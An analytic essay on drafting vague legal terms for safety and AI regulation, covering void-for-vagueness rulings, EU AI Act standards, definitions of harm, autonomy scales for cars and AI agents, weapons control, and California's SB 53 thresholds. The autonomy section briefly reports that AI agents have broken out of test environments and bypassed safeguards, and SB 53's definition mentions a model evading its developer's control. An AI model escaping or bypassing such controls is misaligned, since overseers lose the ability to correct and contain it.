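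Cautious companies keep away from unclear boundaries, an effect that generality doesn't explain. A manufacturer that can't tell whether a cracked wrist counts as serious harm may report it to be safe, and the regulator may welcome the extra report. But a less scrupulous competitor can use the same uncertainty as an excuse not to report. The careful firm then carries more of the reporting burden, so this effect is a weak reason to choose a vague term.

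### How vague is too vague for a US court

American courts refuse to enforce a criminal law as "void for vagueness" if it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or if it gives officials so much discretion that it invites arbitrary enforcement. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) is especially relevant to safety rules because the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a clause that depended on the words "serious potential risk of physical injury".

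Federal law generally punished a convicted felon who possessed a gun with up to ten years in prison, but the minimum was fifteen years if the felon had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". Violent felonies included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any felony that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical ...". One of Samuel Johnson's three earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, which the lower courts had treated as a violent felony.

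In such cases, courts imagined the "ordinary case" of the crime and judged how risky it was, rather than considering what the defendant had actually done. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, found that nobody had a reliable way to identify the ordinary case. One judge might think an attempted burglary typically ends in a chase and a fight, while another might think the burglar runs away when someone shouts from a window. It was also unclear how much risk was enough. The crimes listed in the statute were a poor guide, since a burglar may break into an occupied house at night or an empty one during the day. The majority accepted that either uncertainty alone might have been tolerable, but held that the two together were not.

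The Court treated judges' difficulty in applying the clause as evidence that it was vague. The Court had decided four cases about the clause since 2007 without finding a test that worked for other crimes. Lower courts disagreed even about what they should examine. When the crime was conspiracy, some judges considered only the danger of making the agreement, while others also considered the chance that the conspirators would carry it out. These judges resemble raters who consider different features of a case, so moving the threshold would not have resolved their disagreement.

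The government objected that some crimes clearly do pose a serious risk of injury. The majority replied that having some clear cases does not make a vague law valid. The Court had once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, although charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would surely be unreasonable. So a term can have what Hart called a core and still be too vague for American criminal law.

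The decision poses little threat to most safety terms. Dozens of criminal laws use phrases such as "substantial risk" or "grave risk", and the majority said it generally did not doubt their validity, because almost all of them concern what a particular person did on a particular occasion. A jury deciding whether a driver created a substantial risk can hear evidence about the driver, the road and the speed.

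Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, wanted to save the clause by applying it to each defendant's actual conduct. The majority answered that the statute referred to convictions, and that a court may find no record of the facts behind an old guilty plea. Justice Clarence Thomas thought Johnson should win on a simpler ground. Police had found one such shotgun locked in a cabinet in an empty house, and Thomas argued that possession alone threatens nobody until someone decides to use the weapon. That ruling would have settled the shotgun case, but judges would still have had to imagine the ordinary case of every other crime.

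Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sessions, Attorney General v. Dimaya* (2018) applied the same reasoning to deportation. James Dimaya, a lawful resident from the Philippines, had been convicted of burglary twice in California. The government sought to deport him for a "crime of violence", which included any felony that "by its nature, involves a substantial risk" of physical force. Courts again had to imagine an ordinary case of the crime, and California defined burglary so broadly that it could cover a dishonest door-to-door salesman. The Court struck down the clause five to four. Justice Elena Kagan treated "substantial risk" as no clearer than "serious potential risk", but repeated that a threshold without a number is not a defect in itself.

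The government had also argued that the law may be less precise about deportation because it is a civil matter. Four of the five justices in the majority rejected this argument because deportation is such a severe penalty. The fifth, Neil Gorsuch, saw no reason to single out deportation, since many other civil penalties are just as severe. The Court has tolerated more vagueness in civil laws, so a company facing a modest fine under a safety rule probably has a weaker case than Dimaya had.

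These decisions bind only American authorities, but drafters elsewhere can use the distinction. "Report any incident in which your product created a substantial risk of injury" concerns an event that investigators can reconstruct. "Register any product whose ordinary use presents a substantial risk of injury" requires someone to imagine a typical use, which may be easy for a chainsaw but is much harder for a general-purpose AI model that people use for recipes, legal letters and chemistry. For such a model, the drafter would do better to list the uses that matter.

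### Who settles the open terms

Lawmakers need to know roughly how many gaps a law has before they decide who should fill them. *The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate this. Its 26 participants marked the open-textured words in legal texts, rated how open each one was and gave reasons. Agreement between pairs of participants averaged a kappa of about 0.7, and four people were enough to flag much the same clauses as a far larger group. A small team could therefore mark up a draft law to find the words that already look doubtful, though it would miss those that become doubtful only when an unforeseen case arises.

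The estimate also depends on which phrases are marked as vague. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) includes "strictly necessary" and "at a minimum" among its examples of fuzzy wording in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. People could disagree about whether a police force's use of face recognition was strictly necessary, but "at a minimum" only introduces a list to which more items may be added. Counting phrases like the second makes a law look vaguer than it is.

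Courts traditionally settle what a rule leaves open. They decide on real facts and their decisions bind the parties, but they usually rule only after something has gone wrong and someone has brought a case. Regulators can publish guidance much sooner, as the European Commission does on what counts as a serious AI incident, though a court may later disagree with it. Legislatures can also authorise another body to adopt or amend binding details without a new law. The AI Act gives the Commission several such powers, including one to change the amount of training computation above which stricter duties apply to a model.

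Carey (2025) warns in *Regulating Uncertainty* that delegating a question can leave it unanswered. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The term comes from finance, where it means the risk that one institution's failure could bring down others. In the Act it also covers harm to health, safety, fundamental rights and society. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever a better model appears. The Commission can decide that a model qualifies, and the provider can argue that it doesn't. Carey thinks the Act lets the companies that build the models decide much of what systemic risk means.

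Some reliance on those companies is hard to avoid, since they know their models best, and Carey doesn't want to leave such models unregulated. The criticism is strongest for diffuse harms such as damage to democracy. If a company misjudges the chance that its model will disrupt a power grid, engineers can check its reasoning against earlier failures, but nobody has a comparable record of such harm to democracy.

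*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) takes a more hopeful view of the same uncertainty. It argues that lawmakers cannot remove all legal uncertainty in advance, and that a reasonable amount of it helps regulators learn. Every EU member state has to set up a regulatory sandbox for AI, where companies can develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision. There, developers, auditors and officials have to negotiate what an abstract requirement means for a real system. Their findings can then reach the Commission, which can adjust the detailed rules. The paper still treats legal certainty as the long-term aim, but it warns against fixing the details too early.

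Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how much any regulator has learned. They also cite surveys in which uncertainty about the rules makes companies hesitate to invest, so the learning has a drawback. Sandboxes can help with only some kinds of doubt. Testing can show how often a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose, but not whether a harm that everyone already understands, such as a wrist injury that heals in five weeks, is serious. The people in the sandbox would have to decide that themselves, and it isn't obvious that they should.

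### From the AI Act to a technical standard

Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the detail for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The Act follows the method of EU product safety law, in which legislation sets "essential requirements" in general terms and leaves the technical specifications to standards bodies. For example, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce the risk that remains after all safety measures until it is "judged to be acceptable". The phrase leaves out both who does the judging and what makes a risk acceptable. A requirement like this becomes something that an engineer can test in four steps:

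1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a technical standard that covers the requirement.
2. Committees of experts, many of whom work for companies in the industry, draft the document, and national standards bodies vote on it.
3. The Commission assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The document is now a harmonised standard.
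4. A provider that follows the harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity". Authorities assume that its system meets the requirements that the standard covers, unless they have evidence to the contrary.

Providers may show in some other way that they meet a requirement, but they then have to persuade the authorities themselves, so most will probably prefer to rely on the presumption of conformity. In Kaplow's terms, the standards body works out once the details that each provider would otherwise have to work out alone. An open-ended norm then operates much like a set of bright-line rules, without a new vote in parliament.

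This route was still incomplete in 2026. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report that the Commission had yet to adopt the sector-specific standards that companies need to apply the Act. They wrote after the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a disputed package of amendments that also changed the provisions on sandboxes, so the law was changing while the committees were still drafting. Until the Commission publishes the reference to a standard, following a draft may be sensible preparation, but it doesn't give a provider the presumption of conformity.

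Critics object that the committees end up deciding questions of value. Suppose a system that screens job applicants wrongly rejects 8% of qualified men and 11% of qualified women. Statisticians can say how to measure the gap and how large a sample is needed, but their expertise doesn't settle whether three percentage points is acceptable. That depends on how much unequal treatment a society should tolerate in return for faster hiring. A committee that writes a maximum gap into a harmonised standard decides this for most of the market. Carey notes that the Act leaves technical standards and methods of risk assessment largely to industry and expert bodies. Voters didn't choose the people in these bodies, and a large company can more easily spare staff for years of meetings than a charity for disabled workers can.

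The Commission can check the committee's work because it sets the task and can refuse the result, but its officials may find it easier to spot a missing test procedure than a questionable value judgement inside a formula. A committee could avoid making that judgement by specifying only how to measure the gap and letting each provider set and record its own limit. That seems worse, because the company that profits from the system would then decide how much unfairness is acceptable. It would be better for lawmakers or the Commission to state the limit, or at least the reasons that could justify one, when they ask for the standard, and leave the measurement to the committee.

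## Writing definitions and examples for harm and autonomy

A harm has to be defined before anyone can set a limit on it. According to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of the UK Parliament, the British government understands AI safety as the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI, but people still disagree about what the risks are. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, beginning with "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept and to answer to Parliament for the decision. It also suggests a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, which would cover only the harms included in the definition.

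The phrase "acceptable harms" combines two decisions that a drafter should keep separate. A definition settles what counts as harm, and someone must then decide how much harm people have to tolerate. A drafter who confuses the two may write that a wrist injury lasting five weeks "is not a harm" when they mean that it is a harm worth tolerating. Companies would then stop counting such injuries, and a tenfold increase could go unnoticed.

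### Drafting devices and how they fail

Suppose a drafter defines the term from the reporting law like this:

1. "Serious harm" means an injury that impairs a person's body or mind for at least six weeks.
2. Impairment includes the loss of movement, sight, hearing or memory, and any similar loss.
3. An injury that requires surgery is treated as serious harm, however quickly it heals.
4. The intended result of medical treatment to which the patient agreed is not serious harm.
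5. Example: a cracked wrist that regains full movement in five weeks is not serious harm. The same crack is serious harm if the worker still can't grip a tool after seven weeks.

Clause 1 states a necessary and sufficient condition, meaning that all serious harms meet it and nothing else does. This works if the drafter can find a feature that exactly the right cases share. Duration does not quite pick out the right cases, because a little finger that stays stiff for seven weeks meets the condition, but five weeks of agony from a burn does not.

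Adding a condition to a definition often fixes one error and creates another. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, describe generative AI as systems that developers train by self-supervision, where a model learns to fill in hidden parts of its training data, and not for any other specific task. They admit that BERT, a 2018 Google language model, learned this way but doesn't write fluent text. A drafter could exclude BERT by adding "and produces new text or images". But if a bank then adapted a chatbot's model to output only credit scores, the new condition would exclude that model too, although Wang and Barocas would still call it generative.

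The drafter could instead have made clause 2 a closed list by stopping at "memory". Companies would then know exactly which losses to look for, but the law wouldn't cover a worker who permanently lost the sense of smell until someone amended it. The words "any similar loss" make the list open. Courts commonly interpret such words by looking at the items listed before them, so the items need to have something obvious in common. Loss of smell is plainly similar to loss of sight. In the *Johnson* case, by contrast, the listed crimes ranged from burglary to extortion, and judges couldn't tell what another crime had to resemble.

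Clause 3 is a deeming clause, meaning that whatever it covers counts as serious harm whether or not it meets the general definition. Under a deeming clause in the EU AI Act, a system for one of the Act's listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, always counts as high-risk if it profiles people. Deeming clauses are quick to apply but can lead to silly results. Clause 3, for example, also covers a ten-minute operation to remove a splinter. People may also infer that anything outside a deeming clause doesn't count. A manufacturer might argue that an injury can't be serious if it didn't need surgery, so the drafter should add that clause 3 doesn't narrow clause 1.

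Clause 4 excludes the robot-assisted amputation that went as planned. But exclusions have borderline cases too. For example, it is unclear whether the patient agreed to the treatment if nobody mentioned that the robot had malfunctioned twice that week. Exclusions also need scrutiny because the people who benefit from them are often the first to apply them. The AI Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list if they perform only a "narrow procedural task", and the provider initially judges whether the task is narrow.

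Worked examples help most in close pairs, one that meets the definition and one that narrowly misses it, because the reader can see which difference matters. In clause 5, both examples involve the same crack, and only the lasting loss of grip differs. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. Drafters are tempted to choose easy examples, such as blindness and a scratch, which don't help readers with borderline cases. Readers can also draw the wrong lesson from a good pair, for instance that an injury must affect someone's work.

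Definitions and examples can also conflict. In Tobia's experiments, judges who saw only a dictionary definition counted many more things as vehicles than judges who saw only examples of usage. The drafter should therefore state which prevails. It seems best to make each example binding only on the facts it describes and to apply the definition everywhere else, since otherwise a badly chosen example could change the rule without anyone noticing.

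### Definitions that move the vagueness

The words in a definition may be as vague as the word they define. Clause 1 replaced "serious" with "impairs", and people can disagree about whether a wrist that aches but works is impaired.

The most widely used safety vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), has this problem. Usually known as Guide 51, it is written for the committees that set international technical standards for products from toys to medical devices. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". It doesn't explain whose values count or how to find out what they are. The first edition, published about a quarter of a century earlier, defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The 2014 edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable"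 as synonyms, so the new wording doesn't clarify how much risk is compatible with safety.

The guide names other considerations for deciding what is tolerable, including cost-effectiveness and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. These can conflict. For example, a new guard might prevent one amputation a year among users of a table saw but double the saw's price. The guide doesn't rank the considerations, so a committee that follows it could accept or reject the guard.

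The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model is more circular. As quoted by Wang and Barocas, it requires the model to display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks "competently". Readers can't learn from the word "generality" how general a model has to be.

A chain of definitions is harmless if it ends in words that people apply the same way, which a drafter can check by having raters classify cases under the new wording. It can also end in a measurement or a named decision-maker. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) was written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It leaves each jurisdiction to decide what makes an AI incident "serious". Leaving this open made it easier for governments to agree on a text, but two countries can use the same definition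 and count different events.

A drafter can sometimes do without the safety term. ISO/IEC advise committees to describe the objective instead of using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives, because the public takes these words as a promise that nothing can go wrong. Their suggested "slip-resistant floor covering" is more precise than "safe floor covering" because a laboratory can measure how easily a shoe slides. They also suggest replacing "safety helmet" with "protective helmet", which avoids the false promise but is no more precise.

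### Three definitions of harm

Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The 1999 definition began "physical injury or damage to the health of people", and Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, keeps that wording. It was unclear whether "physical" applied only to "injury", in which case depression could count as damage to health, or to the whole phrase, which would exclude depression. The 2014 edition dropped "physical", and the medical device standard ISO 14971 now uses the same definition. Outsourced Pharma (2021) called the change in ISO 14971 subtle but very important.

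Even a short list varies from one document to another. A second Electropedia entry, from a 2010 IEC guide, adapts Guide 51's 1999 definition to cover "persons, property, and livestock". Livestock were already covered as property, so naming them adds little, but the adapted definition no longer mentions the environment. If a transformer leaks oil into a river and kills wild fish, that is harm under Guide 51 but may not be under the adapted definition.

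Perset and Aranda drew on more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, and their list is wider. It covers:

- injury or harm to the health of people or groups
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Clarifications assign disputed kinds of harm to these headings. Psychological harm belongs under health, financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation under property, and hate speech and disinformation under rights. The clarifications work as deeming clauses and settle many questions the list alone would leave open.

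The AI Act has no general definition of harm. Its preamble mentions physical, psychological, societal and economic harm, but a preamble only guides interpretation. The list in the Act's definition of a serious incident is shorter than the OECD's. It covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

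Four invented cases show where these lists differ. In the first, a user becomes clinically depressed after months of manipulative conversation with a chatbot. In the second, a chatbot invents a humiliating story about a teacher, who is miserable for weeks but not ill. In the third, a lending system miscalculates a family's income, and the family pays 20,000 euros more for a mortgage. In the fourth, a system shows advertisements for engineering jobs mostly to men, and no individual woman can prove that she would have got one of the jobs.

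| | ISO/IEC | Perset and Aranda | EU AI Act's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Yes, as damage to health | Yes, as harm to health | Yes, if serious |
| Humiliation | Probably not | Yes, as harm to reputation | Only if it infringes a law protecting rights |
| Dearer mortgage | Probably not, since nothing is damaged | Yes, as financial harm | Unclear |
| Biased advertising | No | Yes, if it violates rights or harms a community | Yes, if it infringes a law protecting rights |

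Guide 51 does badly on this table because it was written for products like saws and kettles. Its definition is reasonable for those products, since a committee on kettles that adopted the OECD's list would have to consider reputations and intellectual property for no benefit. But it is a mistake to borrow the definition for a system that places advertisements or approves loans, because an engineer could then truthfully write "no harm identified" in a safety case for a system that discriminates against half its users.

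Defining harm as a violation of rights covers harms that have no visible victim. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes systems that scan people's faces in public without their consent and systems that profile prisoners in ways that disadvantage ethnic minorities most. Most people whose faces are scanned suffer no injury and lose no money, but the committee counts their loss of privacy as real damage. Relying on rights also lets the drafter use decades of court decisions about what discrimination is. The drawback is that the definition excludes harms that no law prohibits and may include breaches that leave nobody worse off, such as sending a privacy notice a day late.

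Harm to groups is the hardest to define. Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu point out in *The terminology of AI regulation* that Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act covered economic harm to individuals but not collective risks such as the manipulation of financial markets. The OECD's word "communities" is meant to cover such risks, but it is about as vague as "harm". Perset and Aranda place damage to elections under critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections as such, and under harm to communities elsewhere. The two categories require different evidence. An investigator can establish that a voting system went down for three hours, but would struggle to show that people in a community trust their neighbours less than they did.

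Even a well-chosen list of harms can produce inconsistent risk estimates if it doesn't specify which harms in a chain of events to assess. The Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, notes that a single failure usually produces a chain of events in which every link is a harm under ISO 14971. For example, an infusion pump may deliver too much of a drug, causing the patient's blood pressure to fall, and the patient may then faint and fracture a hip. Fainting is more likely than a fracture but less severe, so the estimated risk depends on which link the manufacturer assesses. The drafter can prevent this by requiring manufacturers to assess every link, or at least the worst one.

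The other fault comes from mixing vocabularies. In an annex, Perset and Aranda use "harm" to cover both actual harm and the risk of harm. Guide 51's definition of risk already includes the probability of harm, so a company that used this broader meaning there would be estimating the probability of a risk, and would count some dangers twice. The OECD's definitions avoid the problem by calling an event that caused harm an "incident" and one that could plausibly have done so a "hazard". But in Guide 51 a hazard is a source of harm and not an event. A safety case that draws on both documents should state which meaning it uses.

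If the British government takes up the committee's request, it would do better to define several harms than to look for one definition of harm. Injury, financial loss, violations of rights and damage to institutions each need their own test, their own examples and probably their own level of acceptable risk. A broad definition also causes more problems under a duty to prevent harm than in a system that only collects reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents by their effects, and an overly broad term there mostly creates extra paperwork, but under a duty it could make a developer liable whenever someone's feelings are hurt.

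### Autonomy in the EU AI Act

"Autonomy" is ambiguous as well as vague. Philosophers use it for a person's capacity to govern their own life. Engineers usually use it for a machine's ability to work without human intervention, which could refer to how long the machine works alone, how many decisions it makes or whether anyone can stop it. For example, a vacuum-cleaning robot may run alone for weeks and decide almost nothing, while a trading program may run for one second and make thousands of decisions that nobody could reverse.

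The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The preamble explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission interpreted the phrase broadly, excluding only systems that work solely with full manual human involvement. A system that produces an output by itself from data a person typed in has enough autonomy to meet this part of the definition.

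On this reading, autonomy has almost no borderline cases, because nearly every computer program counts as autonomous, even a pocket calculator, which produces its answer without help. The definition therefore relies on the word "infers" to exclude ordinary software, and much of the guidelines concerns what that word means. For example, they exclude basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database, and simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's. This moves the vagueness from autonomy to "infers", and the borderline case is now a statistical model slightly more complicated than an average. The Commission accepts that no exhaustive list of what is in or out is possible, and its guidelines don't bind the courts.

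The broad reading also makes the word useless for telling dangerous systems from harmless ones. A spam filter and a program that moves money between bank accounts both have a "level of autonomy", and the definition treats every level the same. This is defensible in a definition that only sets the law's scope, since the Act's stricter duties depend mainly on what people use a system for. But an organisation that wants to restrict highly autonomous systems can't use this wording. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) includes "action autonomy level" among the characteristics that an incident report might describe, and a person filling in that field needs a scale.

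### Levels of driving automation

The best-known scale comes from SAE International, an engineering association, whose technical standard J3016 first appeared in 2014. It sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does what:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
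| 1 | Shared: the system does one of the two | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system requests it | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

J3016 advises against the word "autonomous", partly because people use it to mean many different things. Engineers who disagree about whether a car is autonomous can usually agree on who is supposed to be watching the road. J3016's automation levels also help clarify responsibility. A driver who reads a newspaper is misusing the car at level 2 but may be using it as intended at level 3.

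The scale still contains vague terms. At level 3 the driver must be ready to respond when the system signals for help, and people can disagree about whether someone who is dozing or absorbed in a film is ready. They can also disagree about how many seconds of warning the driver needs.

A more serious limitation is that the level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, not how well the feature does it. In 2020 Tesla told the California authorities that its city-driving feature, part of a package sold as "Full Self-Driving", was at level 2 because the driver had to supervise it constantly. This was correct under J3016, although it ranked a car that could steer, brake and turn through an entire journey below a level 4 shuttle that follows one fixed route at walking pace. A regulator who wants to know how often drivers watch the road has to measure that separately. A law that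 applies only from level 3 upwards also gives manufacturers a reason to keep describing the driver as a supervisor.

### Levels for AI agents

Several researchers have proposed similar scales for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role left to its user. Take an agent that arranges business trips:

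1. The user is an *operator*, who makes the decisions and asks the agent for particular pieces of help, such as a list of flights.
2. The user is a *collaborator*, who plans and books the trip together with the agent and can take over any part of it.
3. The user is a *consultant*. The agent leads the work but asks for preferences, such as whether an early start is acceptable.
4. The user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something risky, such as paying for a ticket.
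5. The user is an *observer*, who can read the log and switch the agent off.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent can have a low autonomy level if its developer makes it ask before acting. Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, base their scale on the program instead of the user. It rises from systems whose output has no effect on what the program does next, through systems that choose which tools to use, to systems that write and run new code by themselves. An agent that writes its own code but needs a person's approval before running it is high on this scale but lower on Feng and colleagues' scale.

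The right scale for a rule depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to ensure that someone notices mistakes in time, the user's role matters most. If it is meant to keep the agent from doing something its developer didn't foresee, the agent's freedom to write new code matters more, and an approval step helps only if the approver can understand the code.

Both scales share the weakness of J3016. A user who receives 200 approval requests in an hour will soon click "yes" without reading them, and is then an approver in name only. Many agents also let the user turn off these requests, so the level can change mid-task. A grade based on an agent's design no longer holds once the agent gets around the restriction the grade relies on. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports that AI agents have recently broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards.

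J3016 can divide driving into steering, watching and taking over because driving is one task. But Wang and Barocas argue that generative systems have no shared purpose, so rules that cover all their uses tend to be broad and shallow. An AI travel agent may search for flights without asking, need approval to pay for them and have no access to the user's medical records. A single autonomy level for the whole agent hides these differences. A drafter will usually get a more precise rule by listing kinds of action, stating for each whether the agent may do it alone, must ask first or may not do it, and requiring someone to check how often people refuse approval. The list will be incomplete, so it needs a default for unlisted actions, and "ask first" is the safer one.

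### Human judgment and human control over weapons

Governments have argued about autonomy longest in the case of weapons. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review many proposed systems, but it doesn't ban such weapons. Some defensive systems are exempt from that review, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

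The United States has defended "appropriate" as an open-ended norm. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and setting. A ship's defences may have seconds to stop a missile, while a drone over a city may have hours. The paper also distinguished judgment from control. An operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each strike that a machine recommends controls the weapon but exercises little judgment. This distinction is a good one and applies equally to the user with 200 approval requests. However, the directive lets the Department of Defense decide what is appropriate for its own weapons, and an outsider has no way to show that it decided wrongly.

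The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that began to promote it in 2013. Many governments and campaigners have since adopted it in the Geneva talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It is stricter than the American phrase because it implies that a person can influence or stop a particular attack, so a commander's good judgment in launching the weapon may not be enough. But "meaningful" is no less vague than "appropriate". Supporters agree that a person who only switches on a machine that hunts for targets alone for a month doesn't have meaningful control, but they agree much less about a person who approves a target area of two square kilometres for thirty minutes.

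States also disagree about how to define the weapon itself, and they can use the definition to decide the policy in advance. In 2018 China proposed five characteristics for the weapons under discussion, including the absence of human control throughout the task, the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started, and an ability to evolve through its own learning. Hardly any military would want a weapon that it couldn't switch off, so a ban on weapons with all five characteristics would prohibit almost nothing that anyone plans to build. The American definition is much wider because it requires only that the weapon itself select and engage targets, but it leaves "select" unclear. If a person chooses a group of tanks and fires a missile that picks one of them, the directive calls the missile semi-autonomous. As the group grows from four tanks to "armoured vehicles in this valley",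 it becomes harder to say that a person selected anything.

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed more concrete rules in 2021. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and require human supervision. An inspector could check whether a mission order confined a weapon to radar stations, within five kilometres, for one hour. "Sufficiently predict" is as open as the phrases it replaces. States would also still have to agree on the numbers, but they would be disagreeing about quantities that people can observe.

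The UN talks have moved towards combining the rival phrases. In late 2024, a draft from their chair called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which takes "appropriate" and "judgement" from the American phrase and "control" from the other side's. Delegations that disagreed about the substance could therefore support the same words. The experts' mandate required them to report to a review conference in November 2026, and neither the wording nor the legal force of any international rule on human control is settled.

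## Setting numerical thresholds

A threshold is a stated level above which a rule's consequences apply. The Red Cross's proposals for autonomous weapons would replace some adjectives with quantities, such as an area and a duration. AI laws now set quantities for casualties, financial damage and the computing power used to train a model. Suppose the reporting law covered any injury that takes more than 1,000 hours to heal. A 900-hour injury would fall below the threshold, so nobody would have to decide whether it was serious.

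With a threshold of 1,000 hours, people could still disagree about when an injury has healed. A surgeon might say that a wrist has healed once the bone has joined, while the worker might say it has healed only once it stops hurting. If doctors' estimates for the same wrist often differ by 100 hours, people will still argue about injuries that take between about 900 and 1,100 hours to heal. The choice of 1,000 hours rather than 900 would also still need a justification.

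### California's threshold for catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. In the statute's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most powerful models will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes:

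- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property.

The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

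Legislators could have chosen other figures. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of the bill with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Both casualty figures fit the way people use "catastrophe", so the word alone couldn't have told legislators which to choose. The words around the figures are less precise:

| Words in the definition | What they leave open |
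|---|---|
| "foreseeable" | How hard a developer has to look for possible harms |
| "material" risk | How likely the harm has to be |
| "materially contribute" | How much of the harm has to be due to the model |
| "serious injury" | Whether a cracked wrist counts |
| "single incident" | Whether ten linked attacks in one week are one incident or ten |
| "expert-level assistance" | Which expert, and how much of the expert's work |
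| "meaningful" oversight | Whether clicking "approve" 200 times an hour is enough |
| "evading the control" | Whether ignoring one instruction is enough |

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent attacks the computers that run a city's traffic lights, and cars collide at several junctions. Twelve people die and 39 lose limbs or suffer brain damage. That makes 51 people killed or seriously injured, the smallest number that meets the threshold. If one of the 39 had jumped clear unhurt, the total would have been 50 and the event would have fallen below the threshold. If that person had cracked a wrist while jumping, the classification of the whole event would have depended on whether a cracked wrist is a serious injury.

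The count also treats a death and a serious injury alike, so 51 serious injuries meet the threshold but 50 deaths do not. An event with 45 casualties and $900 million in damage meets neither the casualty threshold nor the damage threshold. Any fixed number produces some odd results like these. Legislators could have avoided the worst of them by giving a death more weight than an injury, but they would have had to state how much more.

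The exact casualty threshold matters less because a developer has to apply the definition before any harm occurs. Its forecasters might estimate that an attack on the traffic lights would kill or seriously injure between 30 and 90 people, with a one in 10,000 chance of such an attack each year. Moving the threshold from 50 to 60 would hardly change their conclusion. It matters much more whether a one in 10,000 chance is "material". The statute gives no figure for that, although engineers in other fields do set probability thresholds.

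The required behaviours can also exclude far larger harms than the figures do. If a medical chatbot's wrong advice killed 1,000 patients one at a time, the deaths would probably not count, because there would be no single incident and the chatbot would have shown none of the three listed behaviours. A cyberattack that killed 500 people would also seem to fall outside the definition if criminals closely supervised the model throughout, unless the model helped with one of the listed weapons or evaded someone's control.

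Money is easier to add up than injuries, but people can still disagree about the total. SB 53 covers intangible property, such as secret designs, and two accountants may value the same design at $700 million and $1.3 billion. It is also unclear how much an owner has "lost" when a thief copies a file and leaves the original in place. Legislators settled one such question before the bill passed by exempting losses in the value of equity, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. A fall in a company's share price therefore doesn't count.

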